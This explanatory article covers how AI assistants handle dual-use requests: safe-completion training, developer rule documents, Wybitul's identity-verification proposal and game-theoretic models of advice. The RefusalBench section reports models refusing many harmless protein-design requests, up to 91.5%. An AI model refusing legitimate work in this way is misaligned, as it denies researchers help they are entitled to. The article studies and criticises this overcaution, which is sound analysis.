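Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5, the first model OpenAI trained this way, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. According to an AI grader, the share of safe answers rose by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones. GPT-5 was also more capable than o3, so they trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Safe completion again made answers to prompts with unclear intent safer, but safety on malicious prompts was about the same.

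Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale in the controlled comparison. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition. The results from human reviewers are more convincing because they compared answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the otherwise identical refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the other model 30% of the time.

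GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and they measured what the answers contained, not what anyone did with them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work by other researchers on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

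### Written rules and judgement

OpenAI publishes its rules for assistants in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version forbids giving detailed, actionable steps for activities that could harm people, including any steps towards chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (OpenAI, 2025). When information also has legitimate uses, the assistant should give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions or calculations. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to this rule for an August 2026 update.

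A user's stated reason, such as historical interest, does not create an exception. This is sensible if anyone can give the same reason, because the assistant then learns little about m from it. The assistant may still translate or summarise restricted text the user supplies, as long as it adds nothing dangerous. OpenAI reasons that this adds minimal risk because the user already has the content, in effect assuming that a is close to 1.

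Anthropic generally tries to give its Claude models good values and let them weigh the context, because rules often fail to anticipate particular situations. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons.

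This division makes sense in the model. When the harm H is enormous, m* is so small that almost nothing a user says could bring m below it, so a fixed rule does nearly as well as judgement. When the harm is moderate, context can change the best response, so judgement is more useful.

### What refusals cost

A developer's written rules don't show how often its models turn away legitimate users. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues measured this for biology in *RefusalBench* in May 2026. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differed mainly in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from an even more tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. They also wrote 15 requests that any model should refuse, and kept their text private. They sent every request five times to each of 19 models.

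The last column of the table applies the results to 10,000 users, 20 of whom mean harm. It assumes that legitimate users make only the harmless requests, harmful users make only the clearly harmful ones, b = 1 and H = 1,000.

| Model | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of requests about the most controlled targets | Refusals of clearly harmful requests | Net gain in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
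| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 2,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 4,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 6,700 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 8,800 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 9,700 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | −9,800 |

Grok 4.20 refused every clearly harmful request and few harmless ones, so the high refusal rates of some other models were not necessary for safety. Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless requests more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 already refused all the clearly harmful ones. The DeepSeek row shows the opposite failure, too few refusals, with the harm done by 20 people outweighing the benefit to nearly 10,000.

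A model with a perfect score, refusing 75 times out of 75, could still have a true failure rate of nearly 5%, which would mean a loss of about 1,000 in the example. The trials also repeated only 15 different requests, so the true rate is even less certain.

Weidener and colleagues rank models by how much more often they refuse requests about the most controlled targets than requests about harmless ones. This measure counts every refusal of a request about the most controlled targets as correct, even though those requests came with a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be a treatment for it. Refusing all of these requests may protect the public or obstruct a cure, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

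The figures also do not isolate the models' own judgement. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy in similar wording, which suggests that a filter around the model may have produced them. GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the harmless requests even though OpenAI had introduced safe completions with GPT-5 the year before, so a training method that reduces refusals in one test does not necessarily reduce them in every field.

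Refusals are especially disruptive when a model runs a long series of tasks, because one refusal can stop the whole project. If a model refuses each step 3% of the time and the refusals are independent, it will fail to finish about 26% of ten-step projects.

### Answers for people who prove who they are

An assistant could make better decisions if it knew who was asking. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes sorting answers into risk categories, each requiring a different check of the user. In his biology example, anyone could get basic knowledge, but users would have to show ID for some laboratory methods and hold a biosafety certificate for the most sensitive topics. A classifier would examine each answer as the model wrote it and stop any that the user had no permission to see. Developers already restrict access to whole models in a similar way.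 OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, lists two tiers for approved defenders.

The comparison of this response with the others uses the same 10,000 askers and partial answer as before. It assumes that 70% of legitimate users complete the check, with a burden of 0.1 each, and that 5% of harmful users also pass it.

| Response | Benefit to legitimate users | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer to everyone | 9,980 | 20,000 | −10,020 |
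| Refusal for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial answer to everyone | 5,988 | 1,000 | 4,988 |
| Full answer if verified, otherwise refusal | 6,287 | 1,000 | 5,287 |
| Full answer if verified, otherwise partial answer | 8,084 | 1,950 | 6,134 |

The combination in the last row is best here because people who can't or won't verify their identity still get something useful. It is better than giving everyone a partial answer as long as no more than about 11% of harmful users pass the check.

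Wybitul argues that verification is always an improvement if developers require it only for requests they would otherwise refuse, because legitimate users gain an option and strict enough checks would deter the overwhelming majority of attackers. How strict the checks must be depends on the harm. In the example, verified access is better than refusing everyone unless more than 31% of harmful users get through. If each misuse did 1,000,000 units of harm, the limit would be about 0.03%, and an ordinary ID check would probably let more through. Wybitul expects ID checks to work mainly by deterring misuse and helping investigators afterwards.

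Requiring verification is a harder choice for information that assistants now give freely, because some legitimate users lose access. Wybitul estimates that a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests, and that an identity check costs less than $2 per user. The burden would be uneven, since a virologist might meet the check every day and most people never would. Linking names to sensitive questions also creates a risk of surveillance, and researchers in some countries may be unable to get the required certificate. Wybitul proposes the system but has not tested it.

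### Advice that attackers can also hear

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an assistant that cannot tell users apart can still find advice that helps only the right ones. It models this as a game in which an AI advises a defender and an attacker. In one version, the players have limited computing power. If the AI's advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, it also always lets the attacker work out his, provided he hears the same advice and can compute at least as much as she can.

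In the other version, the AI knows which of several *states* of the world is true, while the players know only how likely each one is. Both trust the AI, and both hear whatever it tells either of them. Suppose the players are searching for a treasure that is equally likely to be in either of two places. If only one player searches the right place, that player gets it all, and otherwise they split it. Without the AI's help, each expects half. If the AI could tell only the defender where to look, she would expect three quarters, but if it tells both, each expects half again.

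The result is better when some facts matter to only one side. In one example, a guard chooses between two precautions and a burglar chooses between two doors. Four states, A to D, are equally likely. The outcome depends only on whether the guard picks the right precaution in A and B, and only on whether the burglar picks the right door in C and D. The table shows the guard's chance of winning.

| State | No advice | AI reveals every state | AI reveals only A and B |
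|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| D | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Revealing everything helps the guard in states A and B and the burglar in C and D, so the guard gains nothing overall. If the AI gives advice only in A and B, the guard gets the full benefit and the burglar gets no help. When the AI says nothing, the burglar learns that the state is C or D but still doesn't know which door to try.

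This is the best case for a partial answer, because the facts in A and B are warning information and those in C and D are enabling information. In the treasure game, a single fact is both, so no editing can separate the two kinds. Real answers often fall between these two cases, and even in the model, finding the best facts to reveal can be computationally very hard.

An AI whose goal is to help can also make the defender worse off. In another game from Mattsson and colleagues, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses how hard to attack. The table gives both sides' payoffs.

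| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | Defender gets 0, attacker −2 | Defender gets −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | Defender gets 2, attacker 1 | Defender gets 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | Defender gets 3, attacker 2 | Defender gets 3, attacker 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. He chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

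Adding an AI that knows the defender's strength and can prove it publicly lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5. When the defender is strong, the AI reveals this, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. But the attacker then takes silence to mean weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The same unraveling forces sellers to disclose the quality of their products, but here it hurts the party the AI is trying to help. Private advice doesn't always prevent such losses. In a third game, the AI speaks only to the defender, but the attacker expects her to be well informed and changes his plan, which lowers her payoff from 3 to 2.

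These games show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Most people who ask an assistant about a hazard have no opponent listening, and no real assistant knows the true state for certain. The loss in the second game also depends on the size of the disaster. If a major attack left the weak defender with a payoff above 1 instead of −10, the AI would help her on average.

Mattsson and colleagues point out that checking users in advance, as Wybitul proposes, would remove the assumption that the AI cannot tell them apart. In the second game, the AI could also avoid the loss by committing never to reveal the defender's strength. An assistant that confirms when a company's network is secure, and refuses to comment when it isn't, has a similar problem because its refusals reveal which networks are weak. Refusing all such questions would protect those networks, but companies with secure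 networks would lose the chance to prove it.
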